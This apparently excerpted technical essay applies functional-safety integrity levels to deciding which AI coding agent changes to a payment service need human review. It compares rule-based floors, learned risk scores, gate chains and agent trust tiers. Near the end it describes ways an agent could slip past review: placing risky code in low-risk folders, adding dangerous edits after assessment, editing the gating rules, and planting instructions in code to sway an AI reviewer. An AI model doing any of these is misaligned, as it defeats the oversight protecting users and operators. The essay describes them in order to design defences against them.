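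The two factors of ten need justification too. In LOPA, analysts give a plant's ordinary control system no credit if the problem started there. By analogy, the payment team shouldn't credit tests that the agent wrote or altered in the same change.

A layer may also fail to protect against some kinds of change. Suppose one-tenth of the harmful changes alter a database that all users share, so a staged rollout can't contain them. After the tests, 7.3 of these a year would remain. The other nine-tenths would leave 6.6 a year after both layers. The total would be 13.9 outages a year instead of 7.3, and the score would need to reduce them by a factor of 139, which is in the SIL 2 band.

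Multiplying the factors is valid only if the layers fail independently. If 1 in 100 harmful changes contained a mistake that the tests, the rollout and the score all missed, the service would have at least 7.3 outages a year, however well the layers caught other mistakes. The patterns Carlucci and colleagues describe make such overlaps plausible, since an agent that writes both the code and the tests may repeat the same misunderstanding in both.

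### What the level can be attached to

IEC 61508 assigns a level to a safety function, which protects against one hazardous event. Software teams often find it easier to classify something visible, such as the folder a change touches, but this leads to different mistakes than classifying safety functions does.

| Level attached to | Dangerous change it could underrate | Harmless change it could overrate |
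|---|---|---|
| Code location | An edit to a shared date library that makes the service reject valid cards | A spelling correction in a comment in the payments folder |
| Type of action | A "settings change" that makes the service wait 3 seconds for the bank instead of 30 | The deletion of an image that nobody uses |
| Consequence | A change whose effect on payments nobody foresees | A change that could stop payments only through a very unlikely chain of events |
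| The agent | An edit to the charging code suggested by a low-rated tool and accepted by a hurried developer | A spelling correction by a highly autonomous agent |

Mockus and colleagues found that most incidents at Meta came from outside the folders that experts had listed as risky.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) assigns the level to the agent. It scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, the data it can access, how many people it could harm and whether anyone can undo its actions. An agent falls into Tier 3, the highest, if it scores 3 on any dimension or has full autonomy on a separate five-level scale. A multi-agent system takes the highest tier among its agents.

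Liu, Saxena and Asthana defend this strictness by arguing that many low-risk properties shouldn't cancel out one high-risk property. In their example, a decision-support tool averages only 1.42 but belongs in Tier 3 because it may handle regulated data. Under their rules, the average can't help separate Tier 1 from Tier 2, though they say it does. Any score of 2 already rules out Tier 1, and an agent that scores 1 everywhere always averages 1.

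For coding assistants, the framework adds a checklist of capabilities, four deployment models and 20 specific risks, such as leaked passwords and ways around code review. A tool that only suggests the next lines of code falls in Tier 2, while an agent with access to production systems would normally fall in Tier 3.

The payment service's agent would be in Tier 3 because it acts without real-time oversight and could harm the public. All 2,000 of its daily changes would have the same tier, so the tier couldn't help anyone decide which changes need a reviewer. ARC is more useful for the earlier decision of whether to deploy the agent and under what general controls. At Tier 3, these controls include outside validation and continuous monitoring, and the company's board may have to approve the deployment. Liu, Saxena and Asthana acknowledge that different users may score the same agent differently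 and that a tier can become outdated.

Assigning levels by consequence is closest to IEC 61508, but it requires predicting the consequence of each change. If a learned model makes that prediction, the level is no longer fixed in advance. A workable compromise is to set levels for hazardous events and write rules that use a change's location and type of action as evidence of which events it could trigger. A change that fits no rule gets the strictest level.

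### Disagreement over levels in functional safety

Even specialists who analyse the same hazard often choose different levels. In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) asked three groups of automotive safety practitioners to rate two hazardous events involving a slow driverless vehicle. Car makers use levels A to D, with D the strictest, and a category below A that carries no special safety requirements. In the second round of discussion, two groups rated a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist as level C, while the third put it three steps lower, in the category below A.

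The researchers then supplied rules that linked facts such as speed and distance to the ratings behind each level. In the next round, the groups still chose three different levels for each event. After some members changed groups, all three agreed on level A for unintended braking but not on a level for the collision. They disagreed partly because they interpreted the rules differently. A software team that writes rules about folders and actions should expect similar disputes.

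*From risks to requirements* (Malm, Venho-Ahonen and colleagues, 2015) reports a larger comparison of 299 risk estimates for mobile machines and a robot cell. Participants used a scoring matrix and a risk graph, which is a decision tree with branches for how severe an injury would be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they can avoid it. In eight of the nine mobile-machine cases, the matrix answers ranged from no SIL to SIL 3.

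Agreement didn't guarantee a correct answer either. For the hazard of a tractor loader braking unexpectedly, 15 of 19 answers were SIL 2, although under the relevant machinery standard, the risk is too low to need a safety function.

The method also affected the results. The matrix produced SIL 1 in 13% of estimates, while the risk graph produced the equivalent in 42%, partly because the matrix can't assign SIL 1 to any hazard of the highest severity.

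Malm and colleagues propose calibrating a method by adjusting it until its results fit the known risks of an industry. Changing some cells of the matrix would have raised its share of SIL 1 results to 43%. They also note that participants had only short descriptions and typically about 40 minutes for all nine mobile-machine cases, so real assessments may be more consistent. However, no industry has agreed on reference cases that a company could use to calibrate a method for agents' code changes.

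Primatech's *Use of Risk Matrices and Risk Graphs for SIL Determination* recommends LOPA or other methods to overcome the difficulties of simpler methods. But *Risk Graphs and LOPA Viewed through a Lens of Application* (2018) warns that a risk graph and LOPA may give conflicting results. Analysts can also misapply LOPA. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, an official task group recommended LOPA for setting the SILs of systems that prevent tanks from overflowing. UKOPA (2008), an association of pipeline operators, reports that the regulator found fundamental errors in a sample of the SIL assessments completed since the accident. LOPA at least makes each assumption visible, so a reviewer of the payment example could challenge the factor of ten for tests without redoing the whole analysis.

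Redmill criticises how people use levels. Suppliers advertise a "SIL 3 pump", although a level has meaning only for a particular function in a particular system. Others argue that because they followed the methods for a level, they must have achieved its failure rate. Bishop shows how wrong this can be with the example of a 200,000-line program whose development methods complied with SIL 1. From the faults that probably remained, Bishop estimated a dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours at worst, whereas SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. The program then ran for 3,000 hours without one, so the estimate may have been pessimistic, but 3,000 hours is far too short to demonstrate SIL 1.

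Redmill also warns that analysts forget the hazards a protection system creates. A fire system can release smothering gas into an occupied room when there is no fire. Similarly, a gate that wrongly holds back an urgent security fix leaves the payment service open to attack, and a stricter threshold makes such delays more common.

Better guidance can remedy some of these problems. iESM's *Application Note 9*, part of a handbook on engineering safety management, is meant to help engineers avoid misusing the concept of safety integrity. Redmill himself replies that a SIL is a convenient shorthand and that engineers can work directly with the number behind it. The payment company, which expects two harmful changes a day, could require its gates to miss no more than 1 in 7,300 of them, without mentioning a SIL. That would avoid the conflict between the two tables. But the company would have to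 decide for itself how rigorously to develop and check the gates, because it would no longer have a level to look up in the standard.

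## What the functional-safety standards let a learned model do

In the payment example, the learned score and the human reviewers must together stop all but 1 in 73 of the harmful changes that reach them, a target in the SIL 1 band. IEC 61508 doesn't allow a company to advertise the score itself as a SIL 1 model, and the same applies to any other component, learned or not. According to a note in IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition, applying the standard to part of a safety function gives no final SIL for that part.

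A component can have a systematic capability, graded from SC 1 to SC 4. The grade expresses how confident engineers can be that the developers avoided and controlled systematic failures, which are caused by mistakes in development. A SIL 2 function normally needs software of at least SC 2. To use a learned score in a SIL 1 function, someone would have to show that the score meets SC 1.

### What the 2010 edition asks of software

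The 2010 edition makes a recommendation about only one use of AI, forecasting and correcting faults in a running system. It takes no position at SIL 1 and recommends against this use from SIL 2 upwards, where a team that goes ahead must give its reasons and agree them with the assessor. Scoring code changes is a different use, so this recommendation doesn't rule it out. The greater obstacle is that the edition expects software to be correctly specified, free from design faults, understandable and predictable, among other properties.

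Engineers can specify that a valve must close when the pressure passes 10 bar, and then check the code against that requirement. For a risk score, they can specify only that harmful changes should score higher than harmless ones, which doesn't define what makes a change harmful. The model has to learn that from training examples, which contain errors. If nobody traced an outage to the change that caused it, the model learns to treat that change as safe. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, warns that a model will be wrong if its training data leave out important cases. It adds that further training on common cases can steer a model away from rare but real ones. This matters for risk scores because serious outages are rare.

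When an ordinary program misjudges a change, a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it. A neural network has no faulty line to find because its behaviour comes from a huge set of numbers adjusted in training, and retraining it to correct one misjudgement can alter the scores of unrelated changes. It's also unclear what would count as a design fault in a neural network, because even a well-trained one misses some harmful changes.

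Reviewers also can't check those numbers one by one, because a single number rarely means anything by itself. Explanations help only a little, since the code that Meta's researchers highlighted to explain their score often didn't include the faulty lines.

A fixed model can be repeatable, returning the same score each time it processes the same change, without being predictable. Software is predictable if an engineer can work out how it will treat a new change before running it. Renaming a variable might move a change across the threshold, and nobody would know without running the model. Coding agents often aren't even repeatable, because they choose partly at random among likely continuations and can write different code for the same task.

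### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 offers a way to sort these problems, although as a technical report it sets no requirements. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It first divides AI into three technology classes:

- In class I, engineers can develop and review the technology using existing functional-safety standards.
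- In class II, existing standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- In class III, existing standards aren't enough and nobody knows of methods that would fill the gap.

One system can contain components of different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III. A simple model can be class I if engineers set its parameters by hand, or if they check the learned parameters and can justify them as engineering knowledge.

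This gives a company some reason to prefer a simple risk score. Engineers can inspect every weight in a logistic regression, although it missed about a third more incidents than the best language model when Meta's 2024 test held back half of all changes. The weights may still not make sense. Meta's regression associated additional reviewers with higher risk, but adding reviewers is unlikely to make code more dangerous.

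A score based on a language model could plausibly be class II, since engineers can compare its output with what later happened to each change. An agent that writes code is harder to place in class II because it can receive almost any request, and each request has many acceptable answers and many dangerous ones.

The second part of the classification is the usage level, which runs from A1 to D and depends on what the AI can affect. TR 5469 has no entry for code review. If the payment company treated its gates as the safety system, the levels might be as follows.

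| Model and its job | Usage level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A score that lands low-scoring changes without a reviewer | A1 | The AI is part of the protection and can decide automatically |
| A score that a reviewer consults while reading every change | A2 | The AI is part of the protection but can't decide |
| An agent that writes the gates' automated tests | B1 | The AI helps develop protection that decides automatically |
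| An agent that develops a display for reviewers | B2 | The AI helps develop a function that can't decide |
| An agent that writes code for the payment service | C | The AI affects how often the gates face a harmful change |
| An agent whose code never leaves an isolated test system | D | The AI can't affect the protection |

Level C also covers AI that adds protection, as long as the risk would stay acceptable if that protection failed. A risk score that could only add a second reviewer would belong there, provided the other gates already kept the risk acceptable. An agent that writes both the service and its tests has two usage levels, and the company should meet the requirements of the stricter one.

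According to TR 5469, a suitable set of requirements is foreseeable for class II technology at every usage level, but none is known for class III at levels A1 to C. Existing methods suffice for all three classes only at level D, where isolation prevents the AI from affecting the safety function. At the other levels, the AI may learn only during development, so a risk score that kept learning while it was used to decide which changes to land would fall outside the scheme.

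TR 5469 divides the construction of a class II model into acquiring data, learning from them and producing outputs in order to work out its requirements. Engineers choose the properties they want at each stage, then the methods for achieving them and the criteria for accepting the result. The payment company might require its staff to trace every serious outage to a particular change before training begins. It might then keep the most recent outages out of the training data, and send any change in an unfamiliar programming language to a reviewer regardless of its score. TR 5469 also calls for an overall argument that connects such criteria to the tolerable risk. Making that argument is the difficult part, because carefully prepared data don't by themselves show that the score and the reviewers miss only 1 in 73.

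### The third edition and its unfinished companion

The third edition of IEC 61508 brings these classes into the standard, but the 2025 drafts are inconsistent about them. Part 1, which contains the general requirements, applies to class I, and to class II together with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on functional safety and AI. It mentions class III only in a note, which allows the concept of a SIL to be applied to the hardware that runs any of the three classes. A supplier could therefore describe the computer running a class III model in terms of a SIL without having shown anything about the model.

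IEC's draft of Part 3, which covers software, applies to classes I, II and III. It refers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 for details but doesn't make TS 22440 a condition for class II. Taken literally, the draft would allow software for which, according to TR 5469, no adequate methods are known.

This may be a drafting mistake. The Part 3 draft lists class I separately from classes II and III, which would be odd if it treated them all alike. The two drafts also give different clause numbers for the definitions of the same classes. Even if class III models are in scope, a team using one would find no instructions in Part 3, because the foreword to IEC's draft limits its requirements on AI to references to outside guidance.

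Final votes on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026. IEC lists a clarification of AI among the main changes in the version of Part 1 put to the vote, but its list for Part 3 doesn't mention AI. Neither list shows how the standard treats class III. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition, and the 2010 edition remains current until then. A team that plans to rely on the Part 3 wording should wait for the published text.

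TS 22440 will have three parts. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 is guidance according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 consists of examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the requirements cover AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions. The scope of TR 5469 lists design and development but not verification. Adding verification matters for code changes because a risk score helps to verify code that something else wrote.

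The specification is meant for use alongside functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508 and doesn't replace them. The examples were still at the committee stage in spring 2026, and the comment period listed in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* closed on 11 April that year.

### The separate route for software tools

An agent that edits the program for an emergency shutdown valve runs outside the valve's controller. IEC 61508 treats such software as an off-line support tool. The standard's second edition (IEC, 2010) sets requirements for these tools in Part 3 and divides them into three classes according to what their errors can do.

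| Tool class | Possible effect of an error | Conventional example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | None on the executable code | Text editor | Model that summarises project meetings |
| T2 | Fails to reveal a defect but can't create one | Tool that measures test coverage | Learned risk score |
| T3 | Can introduce a defect into the executable code | Compiler | Coding agent |

T3 includes tools that contribute indirectly to the executable code, so a coding agent belongs there even though a compiler processes the agent's code before the controller runs it. An assistant that only suggests lines for a programmer to accept probably belongs there too.

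A team that uses a T3 tool needs documentation that defines the tool's behaviour, and must assess how much it relies on the tool and how the tool could fail. It also needs evidence that the tool behaves as documented, from successful past use, validation tests or both. Compilers can meet these demands because a programming language's definition specifies what each statement means, and engineers can test a compiler against it. No document defines the correct code for a request such as "add a delay before the alarm".

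If a team lacks this evidence, the 2010 edition requires it to control the effects of the tool's failures. For an agent, this means putting its code through every review, analysis and test required at the code's safety integrity level, as if an unknown programmer had written it. The agent then doesn't need a systematic capability of its own. The team saves time writing the code but not checking it, which is the work a learned score is supposed to reduce.

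The T2 rules require documentation and an assessment of possible failures, but not the evidence of correct behaviour that T3 requires. This makes sense for a coverage tool that assists a reviewer, who may still notice what the tool misses. But when a low risk score lets a change skip review, the score replaces a verification step. A company that relied on the T2 label would hold the score to a lower standard than the reviewer it replaced, so it should judge the score by the requirements for that step.

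The third edition moves the tool requirements into a new annex that teams must follow. In the 2025 draft, a tool's classification depends on the context in which a team uses it, and the evidence can come from how developers built the tool and from its record in use. IEC's draft of Part 4, which contains the definitions, also distinguishes direct from indirect verification of a tool's output. Direct verification depends on no other software tool, while indirect verification depends on at least one or takes place after engineers have combined the output with other parts of the system. A person who reads an agent's code verifies it directly, while automated tests, a risk score and an AI reviewer verify it indirectly. An AI codemod that lands through RADAR without a human reading it has therefore had no direct verification.

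### Assuring the model or the system around it

Researchers disagree about whether to extend integrity levels to the model or to rely on protection around it. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jens Braband and Hendrik Schäbe observe that many machine-learning models are statistical, and propose setting aside part of the permitted rate of dangerous random failures for the model's errors.

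For the payment service, the score and the reviewers together are allowed to miss at most 1.37% of the harmful changes that reach them. If reviewers miss 0.5% and faults in the computers that run the gate account for 0.1%, the model can miss about 0.77%. The best model in Meta's 2024 test missed 11.5%, about 15 times that limit, even when it held back half of all changes.

The proposal gives engineers a number they can test, but it treats the model's errors as random. Under IEC 61508's definitions, a fixed model that always gives the same wrong score to the same change has a systematic failure. Such failures can still occur at a steady rate if the mix of incoming changes stays steady, but an agent can alter that mix in an afternoon. If it makes the same faulty edit in 200 places, a model that misjudges one edit will probably misjudge most of the others, and the gate could use up its yearly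 allowance of failures in a day.

*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert et al., 2023) keeps the SIL and adds a measure of how complex the AI's task is. Complexity depends on how varied the inputs are and how loosely an input determines the correct output. Engineers combine this measure with the SIL to get an "AI-SIL", which they use to choose development and verification methods. A coding agent and a model that scores risk both take varied inputs, but the agent would rate as more complex because the scoring model outputs only a number. The weakness of this approach is that engineers have much less experience with learned models than with ordinary software, so they have less evidence of which methods make a model dependable enough for a given AI-SIL.

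Khlaaf argues that existing safety techniques, such as measuring test coverage, don't transfer directly to AI. For ordinary programs, the standard recommends tests that together run every statement, and stricter kinds of coverage at higher levels. A neural network performs nearly the same instructions for every input, so one test can reach almost complete coverage while revealing almost nothing. Khlaaf proposes that developers first define the conditions an AI system is meant to operate in. The payment company could restrict its agent to two programming languages and a list of tasks, so testers would at least know what to test.

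Bloomfield and Rushby trust the model less. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they start from the principle that engineers must understand a critical component almost completely, and they consider this infeasible for machine learning. They recommend surrounding the AI with simpler systems that guard against its errors, including some conventional components that engineers can assure to a high standard. Christian Agrell, who directs AI research at the certification company DNV, argues similarly in *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (Digi.no, 2026). He says an autonomous ship may misinterpret its surroundings and choose a dangerous course, so the rest of the system has to detect the error and intervene.

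The payment company could build a guard of this kind by having its database refuse a second charge for the same order. The rule would work without analyzing the agent's code, and engineers could develop and test it as ordinary software. Suppose 292 of the 730 harmful changes a year would cause double charges, and the guard failed one time in 1,000. Together with the tests and the staged rollout, the guard would reduce outages from double charging to about 0.003 a year, even if the score caught none of these changes. The score and the reviewers would then have to reduce the remaining outages by a factor of about 45 instead of 73.

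Guards are harder to build for other hazards. A database can detect a repeated order number, but no simple rule can detect every calculation that pays out too much. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge a similar problem with self-driving cars, where a guard may itself need machine learning to detect other vehicles. They suggest limiting the trust placed in such guards, for example by using several different ones.

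A paper at the 2025 European Safety and Reliability Conference (ESREL) argues that the AI itself often needs no assurance. The argument is persuasive for a coding agent if conventional checks would keep the risk tolerable whatever code the agent wrote, but it doesn't extend to a learned score that those checks depend on. The payment service's tests and staged rollout don't meet its target on their own, so if the company uses the score to decide which changes its reviewers read, it needs evidence about the score.

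## Combining a fixed level with a learned score

The payment company must decide which of its agent's 2,000 daily changes need a human reviewer. It can write rules that fix a level in advance, or rely on a model's score. It can also combine the two, by letting the score raise the level a rule sets, or by landing a change only if it passes all of several gates.

Software vendors now sell AI approval of code changes as an ordinary product feature. *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026) reported that GitHub, a site where teams store and review code, had begun to let its AI assistant approve changes as well as comment on them.

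### Fixed levels alone

*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) proposes that each open-source project map parts of its codebase to fixed risk levels. The prototype rates documentation as low risk, tests and minor settings as medium, and core application logic as high. It rates login code, dependency lists and build scripts as critical. Contributors must supply more evidence at higher levels, and a project can require a person to confirm a high-risk or critical change.

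With a scheme like this, everyone knows the level before the agent writes any code. An engineer can dispute a folder's class, and an assessor can check the whole list. Neither a mistaken model nor an agent's persuasive description of its edit can lower the level. Some reviewers ask for such rules. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 15.2% of responses called for sending AI-written changes to the right human authority, such as a specialist for anything that affects logins, permissions or passwords.

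Fixed rules can also close gaps that a team hasn't noticed. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined 26,999 code changes. When agents edited an application and its deployment settings together, 43.1% to 56.2% of the changes merged without outside review, typically in under 31 minutes. A rule requiring a reviewer for every edit to deployment settings would prevent these unreviewed merges. It would also delay changes, since those that people reviewed waited 16 to 50 hours.

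The weakness of such rules is that they usually go by file path. GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review*, a design document from another code-hosting company, contrasts a three-line change to critical login code with a safe refactor of 50 files, which reorganises code without changing what it does. By default, both get the same review. Path rules can separate them only by location, so if one of the 50 files is in the login folder, both changes get the same level. An agent that can read the rules could also put risky code in a folder with a low level.

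### The score alone

A model can take into account what an edit does. *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a test in which Intercom, a customer-service software company, ran its review agent on past changes. The agent flagged a one-line edit to on-screen text, which engineers assumed was a false alarm until they found that the new wording contradicted a validation check elsewhere in the code. Few rules based on file paths would assign a high level to a line of text.

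Intercom's agent now approves 19.2% of changes with no human reviewer. The company comes close to relying on a model alone, although the agent won't approve large changes and any engineer can ask for a human review. Intercom reports that engineers revert 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. These rates compare AI and human authors, whose tasks may have differed in difficulty, so they are little evidence of how well the agent reviews changes.

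Similarly, in Anthropic's security reviews of new projects, teams may approve their own project if the company's model, Claude, rates the launch as low enough risk.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) identifies the main danger, which is that a high-risk change may skip the checks it needs if the model classifies it as low-risk. When the score alone determines who reads a change, nothing else in the scheme corrects that error before the change is merged.

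### A floor that the score can only raise

GitLab's design keeps the model's judgement but limits the effect of a low score. Each change is rated Low, Medium, High or Critical. A weighted rubric produces the first estimate, with the most weight on what the edit does, such as whether it alters encryption or an interface that other programs depend on. The rubric also includes where the files are, how often tests and releases of that code have failed, and whether an AI tool wrote the change.

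Separately, six domains carry a minimum level:

| Domain | Planned method of detection | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Logins, sessions and permissions | Meaning of the edit, file paths | High |
| Changes to a database's structure | Folders, file types and code patterns | High |
| Cryptography and secrets | Terms such as "encrypt" and "vault" | Critical |
| Payment processing | Meaning of the edit, with terms such as "billing" and "charge" | Critical |
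| Compliance, audit and personal data | Patterns such as audit events and data-retention code | High |
| Infrastructure and deployment | Names of build and deployment files | High |

The rule that joins the two parts is:

final level = the higher of the model's level and the domain's floor

A billing edit that the model rates Low is therefore Critical, while an edit outside all six domains keeps the model's level. A mistaken score can cause an unnecessary review but can't cancel one that a floor requires. Groups and projects can add their own domains.

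The level is only informational so far. GitLab's plan leaves blocking, automatic approval and extra reviewers to a later project, on the grounds that nobody can route changes by risk until they can judge that risk reliably. The first stage was still incomplete in late September 2026. According to GitLab's status page, *MR Risk Assessment*, assessments stopped at "queued" because nothing yet turned the model's answers into a score. There are no results to show whether the design works.

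Vercel, a web-hosting company, already runs a simpler version, described in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. A language model labels each change as high or low risk, and two fixed rules override it. A change to 100 or more files is always high-risk, and changes to certain protected folders always need a human reviewer. During the trial, 671 low-risk changes skipped review, and engineers reverted none of them. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the system meets a stricter target. If one change in 1,000 were harmful, as in the payment example, there would be a 51% chance of finding no harmful changes among 671 even without any gate.

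At the payment company, a harmful change lands unread only if no floor covers it and the score also misses it. Suppose the company's floors covered 38% of harmful changes, as Meta's expert lists did, and the score caught 88.5% of the rest, as Meta's best model did when it held back half of all changes. Even if reviewers stopped every harmful change they saw, 7.1% of harmful changes (0.62 × 0.115), or about 1 in 14, would still land. To reach the target of 1 in 73 with the same score, the company would need floors that covered about 88% of harmful changes.

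### A chain in which every gate must agree

RADAR lands most agent-written changes only if they pass fixed exclusions, the risk score and an AI reviewer. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, an open-source toolkit for machine learning, has adopted a similar chain of checks called GreenLight. When PyTorch (2026) announced its plan to rebuild RADAR, it limited automatic approval to changes from maintainers who already had the right to approve changes to the same files. Approval would therefore also depend on the author's rights, so an agent without them couldn't use the chain on its own account.

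If a company has only one set of rules, one score and two possible outcomes, a chain and a floor are the same thing. Both send a change to a person if it fails either the rules or the score check. A chain catches more only when it includes a further gate that looks for different faults. Adams and colleagues give this as the reason for RADAR's AI reviewer, since fixed checks on file paths and other facts can't determine what code does. They add that the AI reviewer lets RADAR approve harmless changes that fixed checks might flag. That is hard to reconcile with a chain in which a change must pass every gate, because a later approval can't undo an earlier refusal.

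Each additional gate also stops some harmless changes. If three gates each independently stopped 10% of them, the chain would stop 27%, or about 540 of the payment agent's changes every day.

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, therefore requires each learned check to pass tests before it can block a change. In *How MuleSoft Is Raising the Trust Bar for AI-Generated Code*, Cazalet explains that engineers run a new check at least three times on the same past changes and count only the findings that recur in most runs. They test it on at least five codebases and require 95% precision. One check reached only 45% on 75 changes because it treated routine maintenance as a system-wide risk, and MuleSoft never showed it to developers. The precision requirement limits false alarms but doesn't measure misses, so a check that found only one harmful change in ten would still have perfect precision if it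 raised no false alarms.

### Six changes under the four arrangements

Hypothetical changes to the payment service make the differences easier to see. In this comparison, the fixed rules use file paths and GitLab's floors, and code outside the six domains starts at Low. Low and Medium changes merge without a reviewer, High changes need one reviewer, and Critical changes need two. The chain combines the same path rules and score with a second model that traces an edit's effects through the code. A change that fails any part of the chain goes to one reviewer.

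| Change | Harmful? | Fixed levels | Score | Floor plus score | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refactor of 50 files, one of them in the login folder | No | 1 reviewer | Lands | 1 reviewer | 1 reviewer |
| A three-line login edit that keeps expired sessions open | Yes | 1 reviewer | 1 reviewer | 1 reviewer | 1 reviewer |
| An edit to a shared date library that makes the service reject valid cards | Yes | Lands | 1 reviewer | 1 reviewer | 1 reviewer |
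| A spelling correction in a comment in the billing folder | No | 2 reviewers | Lands | 2 reviewers | 1 reviewer |
| A refund calculation that loses its minus sign, which the score rates Low | Yes | 2 reviewers | Lands | 2 reviewers | 1 reviewer |
| New on-screen text that asks for a card's expiry date in a format the service rejects | Yes | Lands | Lands | Lands | 1 reviewer |

No floor covers the dangerous date library change, so fixed levels let it through. The score catches that change but misses the refund error, which the billing floor catches, so combining floor and score stops both. Only the chain stops the misleading text, because its second model compares the wording with the code that checks the date.

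In exchange, both combined arrangements require people to review the harmless refactor and the spelling correction. The chain also sends the refund calculation to only one reviewer, like any other failure, whereas the floor requires two. A company can keep the second reviewer by using the chain to decide whether a person reads a change, and the level to decide who reads it and how many people must agree.

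The chain's lack of errors here depends on the choice of examples. A settings change that makes the service wait 3 seconds for the bank instead of 30 could pass all four arrangements, because no floor covers it, the change is small, and the code is correct. The fault appears only when the bank is slow. A stricter default that gives the highest level to any change that fits no rule would catch it, but reviewers would then have to read every such change.

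### A tier for the agent instead of the change

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, combines a learned or measured score with fixed limits in a different way. In AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, the tier belongs to the agent. The system scores the agent's last 50 actions from 0 to 100 on five dimensions and takes a weighted average:

trust score = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.20 × safety + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × compliance + 0.15 × efficiency

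Accuracy measures whether the agent completes its tasks correctly, and safety measures whether it stays within its boundaries and uses only permitted tools. Consistency measures how predictably it uses those tools. Compliance covers how well it reasons before acting and whether it follows guardrails. Efficiency falls when it retries needlessly. The average of these scores corresponds to one of four tiers.

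| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | Write as well, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with review of anomalies |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

An average can hide a very low score on one dimension. An agent with 0 for safety and 100 for everything else would average 80 and count as trusted. AWS therefore adds a separate safety floor, and an agent that drops below it moves down immediately, whatever its average.

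AWS doesn't give a figure for that floor. If it were 50, an agent that scored 55 for safety and 100 on every other measure would average 91 and could stay in T4. Human judgement also affects the safety score. If operators reject 30% of the actions an agent proposes, the score can't exceed 70.

Promotion is deliberately slower than demotion. Every agent starts in T1, however well it did in tests. To move up, it must stay above the promotion threshold, which is 5 points above the bottom of the new tier, for the whole 50-action window. For example, an agent needs 76 to enter T3 but loses the tier only when its score falls below 71, so small fluctuations don't move it back and forth. Slower promotion makes sense because trusting a bad agent usually does more harm than delaying a good one.

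AWS enforces the permissions outside the agent's own program, so they don't depend on the agent's cooperation. In the AWS policies, a single prohibition overrides any number of permissions. When one agent delegates work to another, the lower of their tiers applies, so an agent on probation can't gain access through a trusted one.

For code changes, the main drawback is that a trusted agent has the same tier whether it corrects a spelling mistake or rewrites the refund calculation. The 50-action window is also very short for detecting rare faults. If each of the payment agent's changes counted as one action, the window would cover 36 minutes. If one change in 1,000 were harmful, the agent would write two harmful changes a day, but about 95% of windows would contain none.

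A company could still use the agent's tier as an additional restriction. All of a new agent's changes would go to reviewers, while an established agent's changes would be subject to the floors and the score. Good conduct would then never lower the floor on billing code, just as a good operating record doesn't lower a safety integrity level.

### How a floor can fail

A floor is only as dependable as the method that detects when it applies. In the version GitLab is building, a language model reads each change and answers one question per domain, with evidence, and a fixed function will calculate the score from those answers. The calculation is predictable, but some of its inputs come from a learned model. If the model fails to recognise that an edit affects payments, the Critical floor may not apply, and if the same answer also feeds the score, that mistake makes both protections fail.

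Vercel's model labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high-risk, so it misses 8% and 7%. If a floor relied entirely on a detector that missed 8% of the harmful changes in its domain, it could reduce unreviewed harm there by a factor of 12.5 at most.

Fixed rules and rules that depend on a classifier are easy to confuse in a policy file because they can look almost the same. *Anthropic Launches Claude Ship for GitHub Pull Request Review and Fixes* (Razzaq, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Approvals, which lets teams write rules such as one requiring two people to approve billing code. The rules can use either facts about the change or a classifier's answers. A rule triggered by any change to the billing folder sets a fixed minimum level of review. If the rule is instead triggered when the classifier recognises billing code, it will be misapplied whenever the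 classifier is wrong.

The floor may also exist only as an instruction. *Assign pr reviewers*, a set of directions for an AI reviewer from the coding-tool maker Cursor, forbids the model to approve a change that needs review by the code's owners. It also warns that authors may hide instructions in their code to manipulate the assessment. If such an attack succeeded, the model might also ignore the rule against approval, but a separate program that requires an owner's approval would still block the merge.

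A risk level can also go out of date. GitLab assesses a change once, when its author opens it or marks it ready for review. If the author then adds more edits, GitLab shows reviewers how many updates have arrived but doesn't reassess the change. That is acceptable while the level only informs reviewers. If it decided which changes were merged, an agent could open a harmless change and add the dangerous part later. Cursor instructs the model to reassess an updated change and withdraw its approval if the risk has increased.

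The agent might also edit the rules, so the file that contains them needs the strictest floor. MuleSoft has a check for edits that weaken other checks, for example by switching off a security rule or letting a release continue after a failed test. In 30 days, the check ran on more than 2,200 changes and produced 369 findings, and developers rejected 3 of them as inaccurate.

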